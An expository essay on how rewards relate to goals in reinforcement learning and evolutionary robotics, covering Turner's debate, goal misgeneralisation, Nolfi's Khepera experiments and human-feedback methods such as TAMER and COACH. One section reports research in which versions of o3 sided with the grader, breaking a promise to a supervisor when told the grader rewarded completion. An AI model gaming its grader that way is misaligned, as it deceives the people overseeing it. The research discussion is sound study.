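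But this is only an illustration, and Turner did not apply the idea to carbot. A network with 89 adjustable numbers could not represent the program that scored it, so its failure to seek reward is no evidence about a system that could. The essay *two notions of a goal*, which separates target states from success metrics, makes the related point that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while a person acts and learns from feedback at the same time. Carbot's networks had finished training before the tests, so reward, which had been the success metric for training, was no longer present when the car drove.

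### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first policy over time. He thought limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

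Steven Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. The first few times a learner succeeds, it finishes the task and receives the reward together, so it might come to want either or both. If it comes to want to finish the task and can foresee the effects of further training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes would therefore say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, and he was reluctant to generalise about all reinforcement learning.

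Some of the disagreement was about novelty and wording. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk said that their earlier work on learned optimisation already contained the central point. Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing the target of the training algorithm from the target of the resulting policy, since "the agent's target" could mean either.

Wei Dai described how an agent might come to seek reward if the designer supplies the reward as an input. A curious agent could notice that this input depends on its behaviour, consider trying to increase it, and receive more reward whenever it did. Quintin Pope objected that training cannot strengthen a decision the agent never tries. Matthew Gray, another commenter, doubted this because the network's connections already determine how much it responds to the reward input, and training can adjust them directly.

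Such an input could have helped carbot in the condition without a goal. A reward after a brighter reading would have meant that the current goal was "seek", and a punishment would have meant "avoid". Using reward as information is not the same as wanting it, but it can still lead training to strengthen computations that involve reward. The arguments seem to support only Byrnes's weaker claim. Reward need not become a learner's aim, but Turner's mechanism doesn't prevent it, especially when the learner can predict how someone will score it.

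### Rewards that fit more than one goal

Turner's red object raises the more common problem that several goals may fit the training reward equally well. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

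Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents learned to reach one object each, and 96 learned one object and then another. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

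The training did not determine how an agent should choose between, say, a blue cross and a red ring, but the agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-back pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. A feature that had earned reward in the first stage often remained attractive after the second, even if the second object did not have it. When both training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new object's other feature, so reversing the order of training could change its preferences.

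A designer who inspected only the final reward would miss this history. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts the preferences from the sequence of training objects, but they tested it only in these small mazes. Their results support Turner's observation that training for reward also favours whatever accompanies it. The results don't show whether a more capable agent would pursue reward itself, because these agents, like carbot, had no evident way to represent reward.

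Adding situations in which the possible goals conflict can help, but if these are rare, they may have little effect on the average score. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 999 of 1,000 levels and at the left-hand end in the other. An agent that always runs right collects 99.9 per cent of the coins, so training that stops close to the best average may produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that instead tries to minimise the largest expected regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in the same situation, so this agent's regret in the left-hand level is a whole coin, however rare that level is.

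The article proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training only approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policies the theory requires. The designer also has to make the exceptional level possible, which requires some idea of what the agent might confuse with the goal.

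### Learners that know someone is scoring them

Language models begin reinforcement learning after training on large amounts of text, which includes descriptions of reward and of graders (programs or people that score a model's answers). Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed what this would change. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader influence its behaviour. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, trained another copy on invented documents claiming the opposite, and compared what the copies did.

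They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, a model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

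This is better evidence about Turner's claim than carbot or the maze agents provide, and it counts against stating that claim confidently. Reinforcement learning made these models more responsive to what they believed would earn reward, but this does not show that reward had become their main aim. A model might follow the grader to serve another goal, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish the two. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive.

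Moving the coin lets training correct the agent that runs right, because running right then earns less reward. This remedy may not work for a model that correctly predicts its grader, because that model scores well wherever the coin is. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then can't distinguish it by score from a model that does what its developers intended.

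## A designer's division of a task compared with an evolved one

Meeden chose carbot's rewards but left its manoeuvres to training. Many robot builders of the 1990s also decided how to divide the behaviour into parts. In behaviour-based robotics, the designer breaks a task into simple behaviours such as "approach" and "avoid", gives each one a module (a separate part of the controller), and adds a mechanism that chooses which module controls the robot at each moment. Nolfi cites a robot by Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi that collected food and stored it in a nest. They made separate modules for leaving the nest, getting food, reaching the nest and avoiding obstacles, then trained a coordinator to switch between them.

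The names of these modules are distal descriptions. Nolfi argued that the division should instead follow the proximal description, which a designer seldom knows. He therefore let artificial evolution divide a task and compared the result with a division he had made by hand.

### A robot that clears an arena

The Khepera is a round, two-wheeled robot, 55 millimetres across and weighing 70 grams. Nolfi used one with a gripper in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres, with five small cylinders scattered at random. The robot had to find a cylinder, pick it up, carry it to a wall and drop it outside the arena.

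Its network had seven inputs. Six came from infrared sensors on the front, with a range of about four centimetres, and the seventh came from a light barrier that showed whether the gripper held anything. Two of the four outputs set the wheel speeds, and the other two triggered ready-made sequences for picking up and releasing an object. The walls and cylinders were the same height and covered in the same white paper, so their infrared readings were similar. The robot also had to approach a cylinder when its gripper was empty and avoid one when its gripper was full, although only one input differed between the two cases.

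Nolfi tested five network designs. The last column gives the number of connection strengths and biases that evolution had to set.

| Design | Structure | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| direct | inputs connect straight to outputs | 32 |
| hidden units | four units between inputs and outputs | 52 |
| memory | two extra outputs return as inputs at the next step | 60 |
| hand-divided | one module for an empty gripper, another for a full one | 60 |
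| evolved division | two competing modules for each output | 128 |

In the evolved-division design, each of the robot's four outputs had two competing modules. Each module had one unit that produced a value for the output and a second unit, the selector, whose activity determined which module took control. For example, if one left-wheel module produces a speed of +6 with a selector activity of 0.7, and the other produces −4 with an activity of 0.4, the wheel turns at +6. The modules competed separately for each output at every step, so the robot could use 2^4 = 16 combinations of modules. Evolution could also leave a module unused by keeping its selector's activity low.

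Each run began with 100 random networks. Each network controlled the simulated robot for 15 trials of up to 200 actions, and a trial ended early if the robot dropped a cylinder outside the arena. The program copied the 20 fittest networks five times each, changed about 1 per cent of the bits that encoded the copies, and repeated this for 1,000 generations. Nolfi ran each design ten times. A run took about ten hours in simulation. Testing 100,000 networks on a real robot, at up to five minutes each, would have taken almost a year.

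### A small gap in simulation and a large one on the robot

The evolved-division networks improved fastest and stayed ahead until about generation 500. By the end, four of the five designs performed similarly well in simulation, while the direct networks were significantly worse.

Nolfi then copied the best final network from each run to the real robot and gave it 5,000 steps to clear all five cylinders. Seven of the ten networks with an evolved division of the task succeeded without any error, such as hitting or trying to grasp a wall, or dropping one cylinder on top of another. For each of the other designs, only one or two of the ten networks did so.

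Nolfi concludes that evolved division produces more robust controllers, which lose less performance when they move from the simulator to the robot. Part of the difference may also come from the stricter test on the robot, which required five cylinders in a row without a mistake, while a simulated trial required only one. A controller that handles each cylinder correctly 93 per cent of the time will clear five in a row in about 70 per cent of attempts, but one that handles each correctly 70 per cent of the time will do so in only 17 per cent.

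Ten networks per design is also a small sample. If two designs were equally good, a difference as large as seven successes to two would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. But the other four designs together had at most eight successes in 40, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

Another weakness of the comparison with the hand-divided design is that the evolved-division network had more than twice as many adjustable numbers. Nolfi treats this as a handicap, since evolution had more possibilities to search, but the extra numbers also gave the network more ways to respond. A hand-divided network of the same size would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment shows that the evolved-division design worked better, but not how much of its advantage came from letting evolution choose the division.

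### What the evolved modules did

One of the most successful robots used one module each for the left wheel, picking up and releasing. Only the right wheel used both of its modules, and both were active in every phase an onlooker would name, including searching for a cylinder, carrying one, approaching a wall and avoiding a wall.

To find out what the two modules did, Nolfi mapped the robot's proximal behaviour in a much longer version of the two-switch robot's four-row table. He divided the robot's possible positions relative to an object into 180 angles and 20 distances. The object could be a wall or a cylinder and the gripper could be full or empty, which made 14,400 situations. One module ran the right wheel backward, and it took control when an object was within about three centimetres and no more than about 100 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The other module ran the same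 wheel forward. The first module's area of control was much larger for walls than for cylinders.

An onlooker could say that the first module handles cases where something is close in front, but a designer would not have listed that as a sub-task. The other evolved robots used about six of the eight modules on average, and again no module or combination matched a single distal behaviour. The robots switched modules mainly where similar sensor readings required very different actions, such as when an object was straight ahead and the robot had to approach it, avoid it or pick it up.

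One reason Nolfi gives for the mismatch is that behaviours with opposite names often need mostly the same responses. The robot should approach cylinders and avoid walls when its gripper is empty, and do the reverse when the gripper is full. But its sensors can tell a cylinder from a wall only from a few positions. From other positions, it has no reason to act differently depending on whether the gripper is full or empty. The hand-divided network had to evolve these shared responses twice, once in each module.

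His second reason is that a division by distal behaviours can require a very complex switch. Separate modules for approaching a wall, avoiding a wall, approaching a cylinder and avoiding a cylinder might each be easy to build, but the switch between them would have to recognise the object, which the readings often don't allow. When evolution shapes the modules and the switch together, it can keep both simple. This is a good argument against that four-way division, but it doesn't explain why the hand-divided network did badly, because that network's switch needed only the gripper's light barrier.

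A robot can sometimes complete a task without recognising the object involved. Nolfi, in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, describes Khepera robots that evolved to find a cylinder and stay beside it. An onlooker would assume that they had to tell cylinders from walls, which produced largely overlapping sensor readings. Instead, they turned left when their right-hand sensors were active, turned right when their left-hand sensors were active, backed up when their front sensors were active, and otherwise drove forward.

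Near a wall, a left turn leaves the right-hand sensors active, so the robot keeps turning left until it faces away. Near a cylinder, a left turn soon activates the left-hand sensors, so the robot turns back to the right and ends up rocking from side to side. The same rules therefore keep it near cylinders and away from walls. They work only if the robot turns by the right amounts, because small differences add up and can break the pattern.

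### One task on two wheels

The arena task may have been unusually favourable to competing modules. Nolfi chose it partly because it required very different responses to similar readings. Networks without modules were good enough for simpler tasks, such as exploring an arena or staying near a cylinder. He expected the advantage of evolved modules to grow with harder tasks, but had not yet tried any. He also accepted that his claim might apply only, or mainly, to neural networks, in which weighted sums have to produce sharp changes in output.

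Keijzer objects to wheeled robots such as the Khepera as models of animal behaviour because they don't produce a stable result through variable movements, which he thinks is central to adaptive behaviour. A few motor signals drive the Khepera forward the same way every time. A leech moves by attaching its rear sucker, stretching its body, attaching its front sucker and drawing up the rear. Many muscles work together to do this, slightly differently each time. This variety helps the leech cross gaps and climb vertical surfaces, while a wheeled robot gets stuck on stones and tree roots.

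The objection has less force if the aim is to build a useful robot. *Evolutionary robotics*, a review of the field, argues that researchers should choose between modelling animals and designing robots, since the two aims call for different evidence. For designers, Keijzer's argument may even strengthen Nolfi's warning. If distal words are a poor guide to a two-wheeled robot's controller, they are unlikely to be a better guide to the controller of a body with hundreds of muscles. But the experiment gives no evidence that evolution could find a good division for such a body.

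### What the designer still supplied

Nolfi chose the sensors, the sequences for picking up and releasing objects, and the limit of two modules per output. He also chose the fitness score, which was mainly the number of cylinders the robot dropped outside the arena. A random network is unlikely to drop even one there, which leaves evolution little to select from. He therefore added a much smaller credit for picking up a cylinder, which is a simple case of reward shaping.

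Even with this credit, the evolved robots did not learn to avoid other cylinders while carrying one. Nolfi first subtracted points from robots that failed to avoid them, but a robot with a full gripper rarely met another cylinder, so the penalty had little effect on which networks survived. He then had the simulator place a new cylinder in front of the robot whenever it picked one up. This worked much better, because every robot that could pick up a cylinder now faced the problem regularly. Rarity caused the same difficulty in the example of the coin at the left-hand end of the level.

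According to *Evolutionary robotics*, artificial evolution moves the engineering problem from the robot to the experiment's set-up. The designer still has to choose the robot's body and sensors, how genes encode its controller, the fitness score and selection method, and the range of situations the robot meets. The additional cylinder changed only the range of situations. According to the review, evolution's early advantage in controlling single robots has shrunk as sensors and other control methods have improved.

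### Scores that the robot can measure

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai classify fitness scores on three scales. The first runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score for a walking robot might measure how often its controller swings the legs, while a behavioural score might measure how far the robot travels. The functional score can miss a fault in the legs, and the behavioural one can favour a robot that crawls instead of walking. The second scale runs from explicit to implicit, and a score's position on it depends mainly on how many conditions the designer includes.

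The third runs from external to internal. An external quantity is one the robot cannot measure itself, such as its exact distance from an obstacle. A simulator can supply this easily, but in a real room someone has to install a camera or another tracking system. An internal quantity comes from the robot's own sensors, motors or battery. In Nolfi's experiment, the credit for picking up a cylinder could be internal, because the gripper's light barrier registers the object. The count of cylinders outside the arena is external, because the robot's sensors cannot detect where a cylinder landed.

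Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used only internal quantities to evolve a Khepera that could drive without hitting walls:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1. A robot with V = 0.6, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.3 scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Because of the square root, even this small difference between the wheels lowers the score by 20 per cent. A robot that stands still or spins on the spot at full speed scores 0, and one that drives in a tight circle also scores poorly. The formula therefore discourages the idle solutions available to the two-switch robot when it lost points only for touching walls.

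The whole evolution took place on a real robot in a narrow, loop-shaped corridor, and each generation of 80 networks took about 39 minutes. After about 50 generations, the best networks drove complete laps without touching the walls. They also developed two behaviours that the formula did not specify. Although the robot could reach 80 millimetres per second and the formula favoured speed, none of the best networks drove it faster than 48. The robot updated its sensors and motors only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed it would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings, in a corridor 80 to 120 millimetres wide. The networks also came to drive with the robot's six-sensor side in front, though the formula scored both directions equally. Those that led with the two-sensor side tended to get stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population.

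Floreano and Urzelai prefer internal scores because an external one may require behaviour that the robot's sensors and motors can't support. They doubt that external scores are any more likely to produce what the designer wants. Carbot is a counterexample, because its reward for "avoid" came from its own sensors and it earned that reward by merely turning away from the light.

A quantity used for scoring can also be internal to the robot without being an input to its policy. In an experiment that Floreano and Urzelai describe, a Khepera robot had to switch on a lamp by driving over a black patch of floor, then stay on a grey patch under the lamp. Its fitness was the share of 500 steps that it spent on the grey patch with the lamp on. A sensor under the robot read the colour of the floor for the score, but the network did not receive this reading, so the robot had to find the two patches by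 other cues, such as the lamp and a black stripe on the wall near the switch.

### When the best reward is not the objective

Nolfi wanted the robot to put cylinders outside the arena, but he also gave it credit for picking them up. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider such differences between the goal and what earns credit from an evolutionary point of view. Animals find many things rewarding besides reproduction, and a designer can likewise judge an agent by one score while training it on another. The optimal reward problem is to find the training reward that makes the agent do best on the designer's score.

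Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows. Let F(h) be the fitness that the designer assigns to an agent's whole lifetime h, and let R be the set of rewards the agent could learn from. The optimal reward is:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

E averages over the environments the agent might face and the lifetimes it might have while learning from r. R includes the reward that simply measures fitness as the agent gains it, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than this one on average. It can do better if the agent is limited, for example if it has to discover the best behaviour within a short lifetime. An agent that knew the best behaviour from the start would gain nothing from a different reward.

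In their first experiment, a simulated agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes' positions changed from one lifetime to the next. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the amount of food eaten over 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

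Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards that depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The table compares the best of them with the best reward that depended only on eating.

| State of the agent | Best reward | Best eating-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
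| hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box was half-open for one step after the agent opened it, so under the best reward a hungry agent lost less by opening boxes than by doing anything else. While the boxes were still empty, it learned where they were and how to reach them, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which in most arrangements provided more food than waiting for one box to close. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near a single box. Under some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often, but they spent so much time opening them that they failed to eat the food.

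The small penalty for hunger in the eating-only reward also helped. The agent did much worse when the reward for hunger was 0, although a designer might expect no difference, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The agent started with estimates near 0 for every action. With the penalty, each action that failed to provide food soon looked worse than the untried ones, so the agent explored more.

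Sorg, Singh and Lewis use such limits to argue for separate training rewards in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They call the reward the agent pursues "internal" to distinguish it from the designer's goals, whereas Floreano and Urzelai use the word for anything the robot can measure.

Finding a good reward can be much harder than using one. Singh and colleagues searched by simulating many lifetimes for each candidate, which would be impractical with a physical robot. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead improve the reward gradually, using experience from the agent's own lifetime. The designer still decides what the reward can depend on. If Singh and colleagues had left out the state of the boxes, no reward in their search could have encouraged the agent to open them. The search also relies on the designer's fitness score. If that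 score omits something the designer cares about, the search may choose a reward that makes the agent better at the wrong task.

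## What trainers mean when they reward a robot

Singh and colleagues chose a reward in advance and then left the agent to learn alone. A trainer can instead stay with the robot and judge each move as it happens. In the 1990s this trainer was often a second program. Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used such rewards to "shape" (a term from animal training) a robot's behaviour into one the designer had chosen. One of these robots was the AutonoMouse, a small machine that learned to approach a light. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reports that training sped up learning, and that the robot learned to reach the light despite various kinds of noise and damage ("lesions").

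A training program can reward the command that should be right, or the result that the robot's sensors register. The two policies usually agree when the robot is healthy. If the light is on the left, the first policy rewards "turn left" because that would point a healthy robot at the light. The second rewards the robot after the move if its light readings have gone up.

Suppose someone swapped the wires to the motors, so that "turn left" turns the robot right. The program that judges commands still rewards "turn left", so the robot learns to earn full reward while driving away from the light. With the program that judges results, the robot learns to give the opposite command and reaches the light, because "turn left" makes the light readings fall. Swapping the wires of the two light sensors would cause the same failure if the program that judges commands used those sensors to decide which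 command was right. An overhead camera would get around the swapped sensors but not the swapped motors, because the program would still reward "turn left" as if it turned the robot left.

Judging results has drawbacks too. If a wheel slips during a good move, the program punishes the robot. Suppose the right command raises the readings 80 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20 per cent, with +1 for a rise and −1 otherwise. The average rewards are then 0.6 and −0.6, so the robot can still learn, though it needs more attempts. It cannot learn at all if the sensor that supplies the score sticks at one value. Meeden's program also judged results, and carbot met its criterion by turning its back to the light. Still, judging results seems safer for a robot with unknown faults, since the program doesn't need a model of how an undamaged robot would move.

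Colombetti and Dorigo then treated reward as communication between trainer and robot. They gave a robot a "reinforcement sensor", an input that indicated whether its last reward had been positive or negative. Wei Dai later imagined this kind of input in his reply to Turner. The robot used the sensor to develop rules for recovering from errors, and Colombetti and Dorigo found that such communication helped it learn sequences in which the next action depends on memory as well as current sensor readings. Their trainer was a program, so they knew exactly what each reward meant, which is harder to know when the trainer is a person.

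### Rewards for things that haven't happened yet

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a person trains a simulated robot. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) describes a version in which the player gives rewards with a coloured bar on the screen. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) uses a simulated robot to test an assumption behind earlier work, that a person's rewards are compatible with the signal reinforcement learning normally uses.

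Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people used rewards to guide the robot's next action as well as to judge what it had already done. Suppose the robot has just put down a spoon and is now facing a bowl and a box of eggs. The trainer wants it to pick up the bowl, so she gives +1 as encouragement. A standard learner credits the +1 to its last action, so it becomes more likely to put down spoons.

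People also gave more positive than negative rewards, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*. This can reward a learner for not finishing. If a player gives an average of 0.3 per step and stops when the task is complete, a robot that finishes in ten steps collects 3 points, while one that takes a hundred collects 30. Designers can allow for these habits, and *Sophie's Kitchen* found that an agent designed to take advantage of them learned faster.

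*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) cites a more general explanation from a 2019 article by Mark Ho and three colleagues, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. On this account, a reward is a message about the behaviour the teacher wants, and the teacher expects the learner to work out what it means. A program that maximises reward treats the same number as a quantity to accumulate.

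### A loop that pays

The difference matters even when every reward looks sensible. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) describes a trainer who wants a robot to go to a flag. The trainer gives a large reward, say +1, when the robot moves closer and a small punishment, say −0.5, when it moves away. As a message, it is clear enough that moving toward the flag is good and moving away is bad.

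As payment, each step back followed by a step forward earns half a point, and the robot can repeat the pair for ever. Reaching the flag ends the payments. Most learners count later rewards for less, so suppose that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A robot standing next to the flag can then compare its options:

step onto the flag: 1

step back and forth for ever: (−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

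The second line adds up all the future pairs of steps, each worth 0.81 times as much as the one before. Going back and forth is worth about twice as much as finishing. If each step of delay multiplied rewards by 0.8 instead of 0.9, the second figure would be 0.83 and the robot would finish. The same rewards from the same trainer can therefore produce either behaviour, depending on a setting the trainer probably doesn't know about.

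Raising the punishment to −1 would eliminate this loop. But the trainer would then have to track how rewards and punishments add up, and people who think they are sending messages have no reason to do that. Two algorithms, TAMER and COACH, instead change how the robot interprets the numbers.

### TAMER: predict the trainer's feedback

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, turns the trainer's feedback into something to predict. In outline, it works like this:

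1. The robot observes its situation s and takes an action a.
2. The trainer gives a number.
3. A model Ĥ(s, a), which forecasts the trainer's feedback, moves its forecast for that action in that situation closer to the number.
4. In the next situation, the robot takes the action with the highest forecast.

The robot does not add up future feedback, so it no longer favors the loop. When it is next to the flag, it predicts feedback of +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so it steps forward and finishes the task.

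This relies on the trainer to take the future into account. If a good move helps only ten steps later, the trainer has to praise it now. It also relies on the trainer to respond to the same action in the same way throughout the training, which is a doubtful assumption about people. Suppose the model forecasts the average feedback so far, and a trainer praises the right action with +1 ten times, then stops because they are satisfied. If the model counts silence as 0, the forecast falls with each further step. Suppose a clumsier action once earned mild encouragement and has a forecast of 0.3. After 24 silent steps, the right action's average is 10/34, or 0.29, and the robot switches to the clumsier one, even though the trainer has done nothing wrong. Ignoring silence would avoid this failure, but it wouldn't help with a trainer who begins to criticise moves they praised when the robot was a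 beginner.

### COACH: compare the action with the robot's habit

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which Wang describes in his thesis, starts from the idea that feedback depends on how well the robot already behaves. It treats a trainer's number as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the same total if the robot also uses its current policy to choose the first action, so it is the average of Q over the possible actions, weighted by how often the robot takes each one. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the robot's current policy does on average. The reward in Q and V defines the task, and the trainer's feedback is a judgement about that reward.

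Suppose that in some situation going forward is worth 1 and going back is worth −0.5, and that for simplicity these values stay fixed as the robot learns.

| Chance that the robot goes forward | V | Advantage of forward | Advantage of back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.15 | −1.35 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

Praise for the right action shrinks to nothing as the robot improves, and a lapse gets a sterner response than it would have at the beginning. This resembles what many people do with a child or a dog. COACH then uses the feedback as follows:

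1. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the robot draws one.
2. The trainer gives feedback f, which may be positive, negative or zero.
3. The program works out how each of the policy's adjustable numbers would have to change to make that action more likely.
4. It changes them in that direction, in proportion to f. If f is negative, it changes them in the opposite direction.

In symbols, with θ for the policy's adjustable numbers and α for a small step size:

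change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(s, a)

This has the same form as the REINFORCE method. If f is the advantage, the changes improve the policy on average. When f is zero, the policy doesn't change, so silence after a mastered task means "carry on" and doesn't make the robot forget what it has learned.

### Whether people's feedback really works this way

Wang tested the idea in an online study where people trained a virtual dog over three episodes. The dog's behaviour across the episodes followed one of three patterns, and Wang compared the feedback people gave on the first step of the final episode. People tended to give positive feedback if the dog had been improving and negative feedback otherwise. A method that assumes people respond to each action in a fixed way would therefore misinterpret some of their feedback.

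The result supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that has settled into a mediocre routine is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its next step should be about zero. If people criticise such a dog, they are presumably comparing it with its past but also with the behaviour they want, or expressing impatience.

In a simulation, Wang compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q and picks the action with the highest value. The agent had to cross a grid eight squares wide and five high, starting in one corner and ending in the other corner of the same long side. It earned 5 points for reaching the goal but lost 1 for each of the six squares directly between start and goal, so the straight route totaled −1 and a detour around those squares earned 5. The simulated trainers used three kinds of feedback: the points themselves,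 a verdict on each action, or a response to improvement. COACH worked with all three, while each of the other methods worked with only one or two.

The points are an obvious difficulty for TAMER, because most steps on the good route earn 0 and the forecasts give the agent no direction until it is beside the goal. But the comparison favors COACH more than real training would, because COACH assumes that feedback follows improvement, and simulated trainers never break their rule.

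Wang also used a version of COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One was to "hide" by moving away from a pink ball. Another was to drive to a cylinder, which the trainer taught by using the ball as a lure and later taking it away. The trainer could not see what the robot perceived. COACH learned all five behaviours, while TAMER failed on those that combined simpler ones. The test was qualitative, so it showed that COACH can work on a physical robot but did not measure how reliably.

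### Feedback as a clue to the task

If rewards are messages, the learner could try to decode them directly. Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), including Ho, take this approach in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*. Their agent starts with a list of tasks the trainer might have in mind, such as "go directly to the table" or "don't touch the table on your way to the charger".

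At each step, the agent chooses an action that would be right under about half of the tasks it is still considering. Praise adds a strike to each task under which the action is wrong, and criticism adds one to each task under which it is right. The agent selects the task with the fewest strikes, but doesn't rule out a task for having a few, because trainers make mistakes. Once the agent has learned a simple task, it can use that task as a building block for more complicated ones.

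In simulation, this method needed much less feedback than TAMER or COACH on four simple tasks. More than half of the human trainers succeeded in teaching every mission. However, the agent starts with far more information than a TAMER or COACH learner, including a model of how its actions affect the world, and it can only learn tasks that it can build from its list.

Encouraging beginners also conflicts somewhat with Wang's own study of the dog. Wang and colleagues expect the trainer to praise an action if it fits the task and criticise it if it does not, whatever the robot did before. A person who praises a wrong move because it is less wrong than the last one adds evidence against the task they are trying to teach. The agent can tolerate occasional errors like this. The basic version of the proof requires an error rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of steps needed to tell the tasks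 apart, so the rate must be below 10 per cent for five steps. Wang and colleagues expect the working version to tolerate more. But people who encourage beginners do so consistently, so these errors won't average out.

### What teachers think the robot is doing

Hilpert and colleagues wanted to know how people would choose to teach a robot if no interface restricted them. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. A cleaning robot had to reach some dirt without hitting the vases, and an arm had to push a box of medicine across a table. After each video, the participants wrote down how they would help the robot learn better. Hilpert and colleagues sorted the 204 answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies (TOSS).

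The triggers matter when choosing between TAMER and COACH. Some people judged a robot against its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), which is close to what COACH assumes. Others judged it against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"), which suits TAMER. So neither method's model of the trainer fits everyone. A learner would need to work out which kind of judgement it was receiving, which it can't do from a single number.

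Many of the answers could not be expressed as a number. Some participants acted as coaches, but others wanted to add a sensor, as an engineer would, or remove some of the vases, as a designer would. Several wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the dirt was. Hilpert and colleagues infer that these people assumed the robot had an internal picture of the world and could add a stated fact to it. Neither robot in the videos could do this, since both learned by trial and error from reward. A teacher who wants to state facts but has only a reward bar may try to use it to point at the dirt, much as the players of Sophie's Kitchen used it for guidance.

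Some participants also withheld feedback to let the robot explore or to see whether it had learned. A zero can therefore mean "carry on", "try something else" or "show me what you can do", and COACH allows for only one of these meanings.

Hilpert and colleagues deliberately had participants watch videos instead of doing any training. They argue that people in a live session change their teaching to make up for the robot's flaws, so their behaviour there doesn't show what they would prefer. But as a result, we can't tell from the study how often people would give each kind of judgement if they had a real reward button.

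### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

One way to correct people's misunderstandings of a robot is to have it show them what it has learned. Thomaz and Breazeal, of the MIT Media Lab, argued for this kind of transparency in 2005 and suggested that a robot could look at an object to indicate what it was about to do. They had found that people changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the learner more accurately, so improving that understanding should improve the training.

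Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, classify teaching sessions by how often the robot actually updates what it has learned (never, once at the end, at intervals, or continuously) and by how often it appears to the teacher to do so. In the 20 studies they classified, the actual and apparent frequencies often differed.

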